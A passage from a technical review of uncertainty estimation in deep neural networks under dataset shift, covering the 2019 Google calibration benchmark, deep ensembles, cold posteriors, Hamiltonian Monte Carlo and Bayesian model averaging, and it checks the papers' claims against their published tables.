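$$\bigl\|(h+f(h))-(h'+f(h'))\bigr\|\ \ge\ (1-c)\,\|h-h'\|,$$

so two inputs that differ on entering the layer still differ on leaving it. *Spectral normalization* enforces such a limit by rescaling the weight matrices during training whenever they would stretch distances too much.

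The final layer is then an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows as an input moves away from the training examples, with distance measured on the hidden layers' output. Higher variance makes the prediction less confident. The calculation takes one pass through the network and adds little to the prediction time. The follow-up paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), reports that SNGP kept the accuracy of an ordinary network and improved both its calibration and its detection of out-of-distribution inputs. SNGP can still be overconfident when its distance measure places an unfamiliar input near the training examples. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits would probably give a confident answer for a letter I that looks like a 1.

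## The 2019 Google benchmark of uncertainty under shift

Earlier work had tested a few uncertainty methods on out-of-distribution inputs, but there was no large comparison of many methods on data that move away from the training data step by step. Ovadia and colleagues set out to provide one. They argued that shifted data make the more meaningful test, because corrections such as temperature scaling already do well on held-out data and can fail after even a mild shift. Their benchmark, which they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2019, asked three questions:

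- How trustworthy are the uncertainty estimates of different methods under shift?
- Does good calibration on held-out data carry over to shifted data?
- How do accuracy and uncertainty change together as the data shift, and does any method do well consistently?

Ideally a network's confidence would fall in step with its accuracy, and its ECE would then stay roughly constant as the data shift.

### Methods and tasks

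The researchers compared seven methods: a plain network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, stochastic variational inference (SVI), last-layer versions of dropout and SVI, and a deep ensemble of ten plain networks. They left out methods with a separate detector for strange inputs because some of those detectors need examples of such inputs in advance, which would have made the comparison unfair. They also tried Gaussian processes, but had trouble training them on the largest datasets. On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian process as the last layer did no better than the other last-layer methods.

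The tasks covered images, text, advertising records and DNA:

| Task | Network | Shifted inputs | Out-of-distribution inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet, a small image network | Rotated digits, digits moved sideways | Not-MNIST letters |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 (20 layers) | 16 corruptions at 5 intensities | SVHN house numbers |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 (50 layers) | 16 corruptions at 5 intensities | None |
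| 20 Newsgroups | LSTM, which reads text word by word | None | Posts from ten other groups, unrelated sentences |
| Criteo advertisements | Three hidden layers | Records with randomised features | None |
| Bacterial genomes | Convolutional network | None | 60 unfamiliar classes of bacteria |

20 Newsgroups is a collection of posts from 20 internet discussion groups. The researchers trained the network to assign posts to the ten even-numbered groups, then tested it on posts from the odd-numbered ones. They call these posts shifted data, but the posts belong to none of the ten training classes, so any class the network predicted was wrong. The unrelated sentences came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large text collection.

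The Criteo dataset has 37 million records of online advertisements, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the task is to predict whether the user clicked. To create a shift, the researchers gave each categorical feature a certain probability of being replaced with a random new value. They raised that probability to make the shift stronger. This roughly imitates how old categories disappear and new ones appear in an advertising system.

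For most tasks, the researchers used an automatic search to choose settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate. The search picked the settings that gave the best log-likelihood on validation data from the original source. It never used shifted data, which is realistic because engineers rarely know in advance how the data will shift. The researchers didn't run this search for ImageNet.

### Calibration on corrupted images

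For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each method has one ECE for each of the 80 damaged versions of the test set. The table gives the median of these 80 values and the upper quartile, which the worst 20 versions reach or exceed.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
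| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Calibration got worse for every method as the shift increased. On the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the plain network's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points or more. Deep ensembles were the best calibrated under shift, but on their worst quarter the average gap was still at least 11.0 points, three times their median. Anyone who relied on an ensemble's confidence for those images could overestimate its accuracy by that much or more.

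Good calibration on held-out data did not carry over to shifted data. On the milder CIFAR-10 corruptions, temperature scaling was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble, with a lower-quartile ECE of 0.022 against 0.031. At the upper quartile the ensemble was better, with 0.110 against 0.180, and on ImageNet the upper-quartile gap was wider (0.053 against 0.129). An engineer who compared the two methods only on clean or slightly damaged images could easily pick the one that is less well calibrated on badly damaged images.

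Ensembles also had the highest accuracy under shift. Their median Brier score was the lowest on both datasets: 0.299 on CIFAR-10, against 0.392 for temperature scaling and 0.425 for the plain network, and 0.667 on ImageNet, against 0.726 and 0.733. (The paper's formula for the Brier score divides by the number of classes, but these figures must be undivided sums. With 1,000 classes, the divided score could never exceed 0.002.)

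The errors were mostly toward overconfidence, which is the dangerous direction. In a January 2020 blog post about the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues, Google's Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado wrote that the models became "confidently wrong" under shift instead of steadily less sure. The network in the earlier example of blurred photographs fails in the same way.

Temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of all the methods on the house numbers. But a temperature above 1 also raises the entropy on familiar inputs, such as trucks and frogs, and high entropy on house numbers is only useful if the entropy on those familiar inputs stays lower. The ensembles also had high entropy on the house numbers, and their confident predictions on blurred images were more accurate than those of most other methods.

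### Variational inference beyond MNIST

SVI, which learns a mean and a spread for every weight, did best on MNIST, even though it had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on the held-out digits. Its Brier score under strong rotation was much better than any other method's, but its accuracy was no higher. SVI was less confident in general, and it was right more often when it was confident. Most of the other methods gave confident answers even for the letters of Not-MNIST.

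This advantage shrank on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, SVI had the second-best upper-quartile Brier score, 0.604 against the ensemble's 0.572, but only after the network changes described above. The researchers could not get SVI to work well on ImageNet or with the LSTM. On Criteo, its Brier score was 0.512 at every quartile, which suggests that training had failed altogether. About a quarter of the records are clicks, so a network that always predicted "no click" with near certainty would have a Brier score of about 0.5 and an ECE of about 0.25, close to SVI's ECE of 0.254.

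A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Ovadia and colleagues asked whether the MNIST result was a fluke and wanted at least a basic explanation, which the published version doesn't give. A plausible reason is that SVI fits the data less closely and so makes more cautious predictions, which hurts it on clean digits but helps on heavily rotated ones. On larger problems, the harm from the poor fit may outweigh the benefit of caution.

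MNIST is a natural first test for a new uncertainty method because it is small and takes little compute. But the methods ranked differently on MNIST than on most of the other datasets, where their order was similar. Someone who used MNIST to choose a method for a larger problem would have chosen SVI.

### Ensemble size and network width

Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks per ensemble in the main experiments, and also tested other ensemble sizes on increasingly blurred images. The Brier score kept improving up to 50 networks, but five networks gave most of the gain, much as in the 2016 experiments on clean ImageNet photographs. For the last-layer methods, extra random draws hardly changed the Brier score, which fits these methods' known weakness that every draw starts from the same hidden-layer output.

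An ensemble of ten has ten times as many parameters as one network, and the same NeurIPS reviewer asked whether this alone could explain its lead. In the published paper, the researchers tested this by doubling the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in the plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals under medium and strong shift.

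Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of parameters, because a layer's weights connect each incoming filter to each outgoing one. The test therefore doesn't show how a single network as large as the whole ten-member ensemble would have done. But an ensemble of five has only slightly more parameters than the doubled network and already achieves most of the gain, so size alone is unlikely to explain it, at least for this architecture.

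### Text, advertisements and bacterial genomes

On text, the plain network classified 95.5% of held-out posts correctly. Only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on posts from the ten unfamiliar groups than on familiar posts, and temperature scaling barely raised entropy on the unfamiliar ones. So an entropy threshold would have caught more of the unfamiliar posts with an ensemble than with any other method. Both last-layer methods did worse than the plain network because they made more of their mistakes with high confidence.

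For Criteo, the researchers measured AUC instead of accuracy, because a network can be right on about 75% of the records by always predicting that the user won't click. AUC is the chance that a network gives a random click a higher probability than a random non-click. Ensembles had the best AUC and Brier score at most levels of shift, and their lead generally grew with the shift. But once more than 60% of the categorical values were random, dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles. The Brier score worsened mostly because of its reliability term, which means that the networks' calibration deteriorated more than their ability to distinguish clicks from non-clicks.

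On Criteo, a forecast that ignored the record and always gave the overall click rate of 25% would have a Brier score of about 0.375. Over the shifted versions, the ensemble's median score was 0.366 and the plain network's was 0.385. At the upper quartile every method scored above 0.39, so under heavy shift even the best of them gave worse probabilities than the constant forecast.

The genome task is the closest of the six to a real application. The researchers trained a network to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, with an accuracy of around 80%. They then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes, as might happen when a sample contains bacteria missing from the training data. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct. This figure depends on how many unfamiliar sequences are in the mixture.

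### Checking the claims against the tables

The appendix's quartile tables for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Criteo do not fully support several of the paper's summary statements.

The researchers write that on the image datasets "ensembles consistently perform best across metrics", which is true of the Brier score but not always of ECE. On CIFAR-10, the median ECE is slightly lower for dropout (0.034) than for ensembles (0.037), and at the lower quartile both dropout and temperature scaling have lower ECE than ensembles. Ensembles are clearly best on the strong corruptions, which arguably matter most. On Criteo, the median ECE is higher for ensembles (0.100) than for dropout (0.085) or a single plain network (0.097).

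The paper also ranks dropout consistently above temperature scaling and the last-layer methods on images. On ImageNet this holds only for calibration. Dropout's median Brier score there was 0.754, worse than temperature scaling (0.726), last-layer dropout (0.723) and even the plain network (0.733). A lower ECE with a higher Brier score most likely means that dropout's confidence matched its accuracy better, but its predictions were less accurate or less informative. The lack of an automatic search on ImageNet may partly explain this, since dropout depends on a well-chosen dropout rate. Another NeurIPS reviewer had recommended better tuning of the dropout models.

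On ImageNet, last-layer dropout had a lower median ECE than the plain network (0.071 against 0.102) and a slightly better Brier score, although the paper's text describes both last-layer methods as worse than the plain network on shifted images.

Temperature scaling usually helps under shift, but much less than its held-out results would suggest. In the tables, it improved on the plain network at every quartile of ECE and Brier score for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It did harm only on Criteo, where it raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391. A likely cause is that the best temperature for the held-out records was below 1, which makes a network more confident and so worsens its overconfidence under shift. The blog post about the work of Ovadia and colleagues nevertheless says that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data".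 The gap between claim and results is larger for temperature scaling than for any other method.

For CIFAR-10, the tables list the quartiles of negative log-likelihood from high to low but those of the other measures from low to high, probably because the labels of the upper and lower quartiles were swapped by mistake. The comparisons here therefore rely on ECE and the Brier score.

### Synthetic shifts and later tests on real ones

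The benchmark's shifted inputs are all artificial: images damaged by an algorithm, digits rotated by a known angle, and advertising records with random values. A new hospital scanner may change an image in ways unlike any of the 16 corruptions. The text and genome tasks use real data, but they test unfamiliar classes rather than familiar classes under new conditions. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used only one out-of-distribution image set, and a reviewer asked whether the ranking would hold for sets more or less similar to the training data.

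The networks are also dated. ResNet-20 was small even in 2019, and each image network was trained only on its own dataset, without the pretraining on much larger datasets that later became common.

Small differences between methods also need caution. Ovadia and colleagues released predictions from five independently trained models per method for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Criteo, but only one set of predictions per method for ImageNet. Without repeated training runs, we can't tell whether a gap of 0.003 in the ImageNet Brier scores, such as the one between temperature scaling and last-layer dropout, is due to chance. The ensemble's lead of about 0.06 is much less likely to be due to chance.

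Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) later tested the main result on real shifts in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models for eight tasks, with shifts that included different mammography scanners, different stains on tissue slides and wildlife cameras in new locations. Their ensembles combined three models chosen at random from a pool with several architectures, so they were smaller and more varied than Google's. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models, whichever calibration method was used. This is good evidence that the advantage of ensembles isn't a product of artificial corruptions.

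The same experiments help explain temperature scaling's weakness under shift. For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used to fit the temperature. A texture set about a tenth the size of the validation set was enough to improve calibration under shift, though often at the expense of calibration on held-out data. The weakness therefore comes partly from the data used to fit the temperature, not only from the use of a single number. For ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse, and fitting an ordinary temperature to each member before averaging worked better. The study left out Bayesian training methods such as SVI, so it doesn't show whether SVI's success on MNIST could carry over to real shifts.

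*Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) gives narrower evidence, from models trained on tissue slides from one of two CAMELYON collections and tested on the other. The entropy of an ensemble's predictions still helped to separate correct from incorrect diagnoses on the second collection, while uncertainty estimates from a single model were not always sufficient. This supports using an ensemble's entropy to decide which slides a pathologist should check, but it doesn't show that the predicted probabilities were calibrated.

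### The released code and Uncertainty Baselines

Google released the code for Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark, along with the trained models and their predictions, so that others could compute new measures without repeating the training. According to the notes that accompany the code, Google no longer maintains it, and development has moved to a larger collection called Uncertainty Baselines.

Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) write in *Uncertainty Baselines* that papers looking back over a field often find that a simple method, properly tuned, beats newer and more elaborate ones, because the original comparisons used a badly tuned version of the simple method. The dropout results on ImageNet show how hard it can be to rule out poor tuning. Nado, who also worked on the 2019 benchmark, and his colleagues at Google and several universities therefore published a collection of tuned, self-contained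 implementations that other researchers can copy and change.

The 2021 release had 83 of these implementations, covering 19 methods and nine tasks, with at least five measures for each task. The methods include deep ensembles, dropout and SVI, and the more efficient designs BatchEnsemble, MIMO and SNGP. According to *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (Nado and Tran, 2021), the collection merges the 2019 benchmark with two others. It adds tasks closer to practical use, such as detecting diabetic eye disease (with 35,126 training images), recognising toxic comments on Wikipedia and sorting requests to a dialogue system into 150 types.

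Some of the additions address weaknesses of the 2019 study. Nado and colleagues reported all results over several random seeds. They tested ImageNet networks on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs, as well as on the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C. For the eye-disease task, they searched for good settings in two rounds of 50 trials each and released the search results so that later researchers can tune rival methods with the same effort.

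The 2021 paper's chart of eight methods on ImageNet deliberately omits their names, because its purpose was to show what the collection offers. The paper names no new best method, and readers who want a ranking have to consult the online leaderboards. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded an update to the code as late as 29 April 2025.

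## Why averaging over models helps and where it fails

Averaging the predictions of several networks comes with one guarantee. As Abe, Buchanan and colleagues show in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), the Brier score of the averaged probabilities $\bar p$ equals the members' average Brier score minus the variance of their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{BS}(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{BS}(p_m)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,k}).$$

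The Brier score here is summed over the classes, not divided by their number. In the earlier example, three networks gave the strange picture probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.05 for "cat". If it does show a cat, the networks' scores average 0.708 and the ensemble scores 0.411. If it doesn't, the networks average 0.895 and the ensemble scores 0.598. The ensemble's score is better by 0.297 in both cases, and it would be no better if the networks agreed.

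The formula holds for every input, shifted or not, but it only compares the ensemble's score with the average score of its members. The ensemble can still score badly, and its best member may beat it. The formula also shows that an ensemble can beat that average only if its members disagree, which raises the question of why separately trained networks disagree more than samples from dropout or SVI.

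### Separate starts reach different functions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, looked for the answer in the *loss landscape*. Each point on this landscape is a possible setting of a network's parameters, and the height of the ground is the training loss. Training moves downhill from a random starting point, and many valleys are about equally deep. They hypothesized that dropout and SVI sample from around the floor of one valley, while the members of an ensemble end up in different valleys and compute different functions.

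Two distant parameter settings may compute the same function, so distance alone doesn't show whether two networks make different predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions. The researchers therefore also measured *disagreement*, the share of images for which two networks predict different classes. Snapshots from a single training run were similar in both parameters and predictions. Networks from different random starts had parameter vectors at nearly right angles to each other, and their predictions differed much more.

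They then sampled around a trained network in four ways. They moved its parameters in random directions, applied dropout at various rates, and drew parameters from two normal distributions fitted to the parameter values from the last steps of training. One distribution treated every parameter as independent, and the other kept the main correlations between parameters. On a two-dimensional map of the predictions, all the samples stayed close to the training run they came from.

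Disagreement alone is easy to produce, since damaging a network makes it disagree with its former self. The researchers therefore divided disagreement by the sampled network's error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. They also worked out how much two networks would disagree if their predictions were unrelated except through the right answer. With accuracies $a$ and $a^*$ and $C$ classes, the share is

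$$(1-a^*)\,a+(1-a)\,a^*+(1-a)(1-a^*)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1},$$

or 18.9% for two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes. Separately trained networks fell short of this limit, but they combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the four sampling methods. Their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

The difference also grew as the images became more corrupted. On SVHN's images of house numbers, the measure of disagreement was 0.384 for separate runs of a CIFAR-10 network, 0.155 for random directions and 0.034 for the independent normal distributions. This fits the ensembles' lead in the 2019 benchmark, since averaging similar functions does not reduce their overconfidence.

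Curved paths of low loss connect the separate solutions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes the solutions as divided by barriers of high loss, but the barriers exist only along a straight line between them. Fort and colleagues found that accuracy stays nearly constant along a curved low-loss path while the predictions change, so solutions with equal loss can make different predictions even without a barrier between them.

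This is good evidence that local samples lack variety. It explains SVI's results less directly, because the normal distributions in these experiments came from ordinary training runs, not from training with SVI's loss. Combining local sampling with separate starts still generally did better than separate starts alone.

### Cold posteriors

If dropout and SVI do worse because they cover only part of the posterior, a more accurate approximation should do better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found the opposite. The team, most of whom were at Google, used a sampling method that adds random noise to each training step, so that the parameters keep moving among good settings instead of settling on one. They sampled from a family of distributions

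$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal D)\ \propto\ \bigl[p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}.$$

This temperature $T$ acts on the distribution over parameters and is unrelated to the one in temperature scaling. The true posterior has $T=1$, while a *cold posterior* has $T<1$ and concentrates on the parameter settings that fit best. At $T=0.1$, each training example counts as if it had appeared ten times.

For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaging over the true posterior gave worse predictions than a single ordinary network. Accuracy and negative log-likelihood improved greatly when the posterior's temperature $T$ was lowered below 0.1, and stayed better down to $T=0.0001$. Lowering the temperature also improved the Brier score and ECE. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

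Bayesian theory gives no reason to count the data ten times, so the result suggests a fault in the sampling, the prior or the likelihood. The researchers tried to rule out the sampling as the cause. On artificial data generated from the prior, $T=1$ worked best, as it should, and their sampler agreed closely with a slower and more exact one. They also found that earlier work had often cooled the posterior with little comment, once because of a programming mistake. Papers on variational methods had done something similar by multiplying the KL term in the loss by a factor between 1/2 and 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that did well at $T=1$, and asked what use it would be to approximate the posterior more accurately if the true posterior predicts badly.

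One reply is that cooling corrects a wrong assumption about the labels. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, point out that the usual priors can greatly overestimate the noise in the labels of datasets such as CIFAR-10. People labelled those images carefully, so a second label for the same photograph would add little information, and a cold posterior can express that belief better than the standard one. For Gaussian process regression, every positive temperature gives an exact posterior under some modified prior. There is no such equivalence for classification, where Wenzel and colleagues found the effect, so the argument makes cooling reasonable there without making it strictly Bayesian. (Jasper Snoek was an author of both papers, and of the 2019 benchmark.)

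### Sampling the posterior at great expense

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) gave a second reply in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, where they tried to remove the approximation almost entirely. They used *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC), which moves through parameter space like a particle sliding over a surface whose shape the posterior determines. Unlike the samplers that need less computation, HMC computes the slope from the whole training set at every step and corrects for the error of taking finite steps.

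For CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps. The researchers, from New York University and Google Research, ran three chains on 512 of Google's TPU chips and kept 240 samples from each. The total computation equalled more than 60 million passes through the training data. They used HMC to find out what the posterior predicts, and don't propose it as a practical method.

With this sampler, $T=1$ gave higher accuracy and log-likelihood on film reviews than any other temperature. Izmailov and colleagues also reran the earlier team's code and traced the cold-posterior effect largely to *data augmentation*, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as flipped or cropped ones. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. Augmentation gives the network more data than the posterior formula counts, so some cooling may be a fair correction. This explains the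 CIFAR-10 result well, but not the film-review result, because flips and crops don't apply to text. The two studies may differ on film reviews because of their samplers or other settings.

The comparison on clean and corrupted images was less favourable to Bayesian methods:

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| SVI | 86.5% | 75.4% |
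| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| SGLD (a cheap noisy sampler) | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |

HMC was the most accurate method on clean images and the least accurate on corrupted ones. Its accuracy fell by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for the ensemble. (Clean accuracy is low for all methods partly because none of them used data augmentation.) Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the least accurate method under shift, after spending more computation on it than on all the others.

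HMC made many more mistakes on damaged images, but it was better than the ensemble at recognising images from classes it had not been trained on. When the researchers used low confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, HMC had an AUC of 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. On CIFAR-100 images the two were almost equal. A method designed for the task reached 0.991 on the house numbers.

Izmailov and colleagues defend the Bayesian approach based on the results on clean images. They also found that deep ensembles chose the same class as HMC on 91.5% of these images, compared with 88.8% for SVI, and they take this as evidence that ensembles are approximately Bayesian. They see the success of ensembles as a reason to get closer to the true posterior.

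On corrupted images, two refinements of SGLD agreed with HMC more often than plain SGLD did, but both were less accurate, at 76.4% and 73.4%. If being closer to the posterior lowers accuracy under shift, it can't be what makes ensembles robust. Varied predictions alone can't explain it either, because the HMC samples also made widely different predictions. To be robust, an ensemble needs members that disagree but still classify corrupted images fairly well.

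Nobody can prove, however, that HMC has reached the whole posterior. The three chains still differed in some directions of parameter space, although a standard test found little difference between the chains for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10.

### Weights that the training data never constrain

Why should the posterior do so badly on corrupted images? Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to parameters about which the training data contain no information. Their simplest example is MNIST, where the pixels in the corners are black, with value zero, in every training image. A unit in the first layer computes

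$$z=\phi\Bigl(\sum_i w_i x_i+b\Bigr),$$

where $x_i$ are the pixels, $w_i$ the weights, $b$ a constant that the network learns and $\phi$ a nonlinear function. If $x_i=0$ in every training image, then $w_i$ never affects a prediction and the likelihood doesn't depend on it. With a prior that treats the weights as independent, Bayes' rule leaves that weight exactly where it started:

$$p(w_i\mid\mathcal D)=p(w_i).$$

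Every posterior sample therefore has a random value for this weight. This is harmless as long as the corner stays black. If noise or fog brightens it, the network multiplies the new pixel values by random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

Suppose that 100 such pixels rise from 0 to 0.5 and that the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of $\alpha$. Their combined contribution to the unit's input then has a standard deviation of $\alpha\sqrt{100\times0.25}=5\alpha$. If the network were linear, averaging over many samples would cancel these contributions, because they are as often negative as positive. But the usual $\phi$ replaces negative values with zero. A unit whose other inputs add up to zero would then have an average output of about $2\alpha$ instead of 0, so averaging does not remove the distortion.

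Ordinary training avoids this because it penalizes large weights. The penalty pushes any weight that doesn't help the fit towards zero, and the trained network ignores the corner pixels even when they light up. A deep ensemble averages several such networks, so it ignores them too. The researchers say that dropout and some other approximate methods avoid the problem for related reasons, because they stay close to an ordinary trained solution. Staying close looked like a weakness in the loss-landscape experiments, but it protects these methods here.

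The argument applies not only to black pixels but to any fixed combination of inputs that has the same value throughout the training data. The posterior equals the prior in the corresponding direction. For convolutional networks, the same applies to the small image patches that each filter processes. Noise breaks these regularities, while shifting or rotating an image mostly preserves them, so noise should do more harm, and the experiments showed that it did. In a direct test on MNIST, the researchers added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This barely affected ordinary networks but reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average.

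Bayesian model averaging can be much less accurate than other methods on corrupted images. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average of a 20-layer network was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network, even though the Bayesian average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate on clean images. On foggy or brightened MNIST digits, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

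Cooling addresses part of the problem because raising a normal prior to the power $1/T$ multiplies its variance by $T$. At $T=0.01$, the unconstrained weights have a tenth of their former standard deviation. Izmailov and colleagues found that this helped against some kinds of noise, but it gave worse results on MNIST images with altered brightness or added stripes and did little on average. They had more success giving the first layer's weights a prior whose variance in each direction follows the variance of the training images in that direction, so it is close to zero where the images never vary. With this prior, Bayesian networks became competitive with deep ensembles, though on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast they still did worse than a single ordinary network.

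Defenders of Bayesian methods can fairly blame the prior. The standard prior treats a corner pixel as no less likely to matter than a central one, and the posterior should keep that assumption when the data provide no evidence about it. But the user must then choose a prior for directions in which the training data offer no guidance, which is where shifted inputs are likely to fall. Ensembles also rely on an assumption in those directions, set by the penalty on weights. The penalty shrinks unused weights, which would otherwise keep their random starting values, so the ensemble ignores whatever is new in the input. This works well when the new thing is fog, but if a bright corner carried real information, every member would overlook it and the ensemble would give no warning.

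### One larger network instead of several

The loss-landscape explanation credits disagreement with the ensemble's good behaviour under shift. Abe and colleagues, at Columbia University, tested whether disagreement adds anything that a better single network would not. They measured a network's own uncertainty as $U(p)=1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. Like entropy, the uncertainty of an ensemble then splits exactly in two:

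$$U(\bar p)=\underbrace{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,k})}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{members' own uncertainty}}.$$

For the strange cat picture, the total is 0.496, of which disagreement supplies 0.297.

Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images because the individual networks were less sure of their predictions. When familiar and shifted images were matched on the members' own uncertainty, disagreement was almost identical in ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Any differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. On average, a single network's own uncertainty therefore already contained the signal of unfamiliarity found in the ensemble's disagreement.

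This weakens the common practice of reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which Abe and colleagues advise treating with caution. They add that exact Bayesian inference does show extra variance on shifted data in this comparison, so ensemble members are not true posterior samples. However, all their test sets contain shifted inputs from known classes, so the result doesn't cover the house numbers on which Fort and colleagues found strong disagreement. The result is also an average over many images, so it doesn't rule out single pictures like the one in the example.

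An ensemble of four 18-layer networks and one wider network had equal Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. More surprisingly, both improved on a single small network for mostly the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on the new ones.

The broadest test used 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. A single network's held-out performance predicts its performance under shift fairly well, and the ensembles followed the same trend, doing better on shifted images only by as much as their better held-out scores would predict. This was true for accuracy, log-likelihood and the Brier score, and also for ensembles that mixed architectures and for more efficient designs such as BatchEnsemble and MIMO.

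This result seems to contradict the 2019 width experiment, in which Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters and saw no gain under medium or strong shift. Both results can be true if extra width helps under shift only when it first improves held-out performance. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether making a network larger was enough, while Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on held-out data, however those networks reached that performance. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

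The calibration results also need careful interpretation because, among single networks, ECE on held-out data was hardly related to ECE under shift, leaving no trend to compare the ensembles with. The researchers instead used a squared version of ECE. On ImageNet, this measure separated the single networks by architecture into one group that was well calibrated under shift and another that was poorly calibrated. The 2019 finding that ensembles have lower ECE than single networks of the same architecture still stands, but the choice of architecture may matter as much as averaging.

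The choice then depends mostly on memory and training compute. Five copies of a language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, need 700 gigabytes instead of 140, and each copy needs its own training run. For a small network, an ensemble is still the more predictable way to improve performance, because the Brier guarantee holds without any search for a better architecture.

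### Averaging networks that are already cautious

Averaging corrects overconfidence partly because it lowers confidence. The highest probability in an average cannot exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities, and it is lower whenever the members favour different classes. Accuracy usually rises at the same time. Both changes narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy if the members were overconfident, but widen it if they were underconfident. For example, if each member is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 88%, and the ensemble is right 92% of the time with an average confidence of 86%, the gap grows from 2 points to 6.

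Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google Brain, found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* that using the two techniques together improved accuracy but could harm calibration, although each alone gave good uncertainty estimates. Some augmentation techniques soften the labels, for instance by blending a picture of a cat with one of a dog and labeling the result 70% cat and 30% dog. Networks trained this way are less confident, and averaging their predictions lowers confidence again. The researchers proposed a correction that gave better accuracy and calibration than either technique alone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

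Whether augmentation harms an ensemble's calibration depends on how one combines them. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) gives each member a different augmentation and mixes in some unaltered images to avoid miscalibration on familiar data. It reports better calibration and accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. Different augmentations plausibly make the members disagree more, and the unaltered images limit the loss of confidence. An engineer who adds augmentation to an ensemble should check the calibration of the finished ensemble, because well-calibrated members don't guarantee a well-calibrated ensemble.

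### Unusual patients in medical tables

Most of this evidence comes from small photographs, whereas hospital records are tables of ages, blood values and diagnoses. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) describes ways to test uncertainty on such records. One test removes a group of patients, such as all emergency admissions, from the training data and checks whether the model is less certain about that group than about ordinary test patients. The AUC measures how well the uncertainty separates the two groups, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Another test corrupts some values, as a faulty sensor or a typing error might.

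*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested a large variety of uncertainty methods on clinically relevant patient groups. Almost all the methods failed to identify the unusual patients convincingly, which partly contradicts earlier findings.

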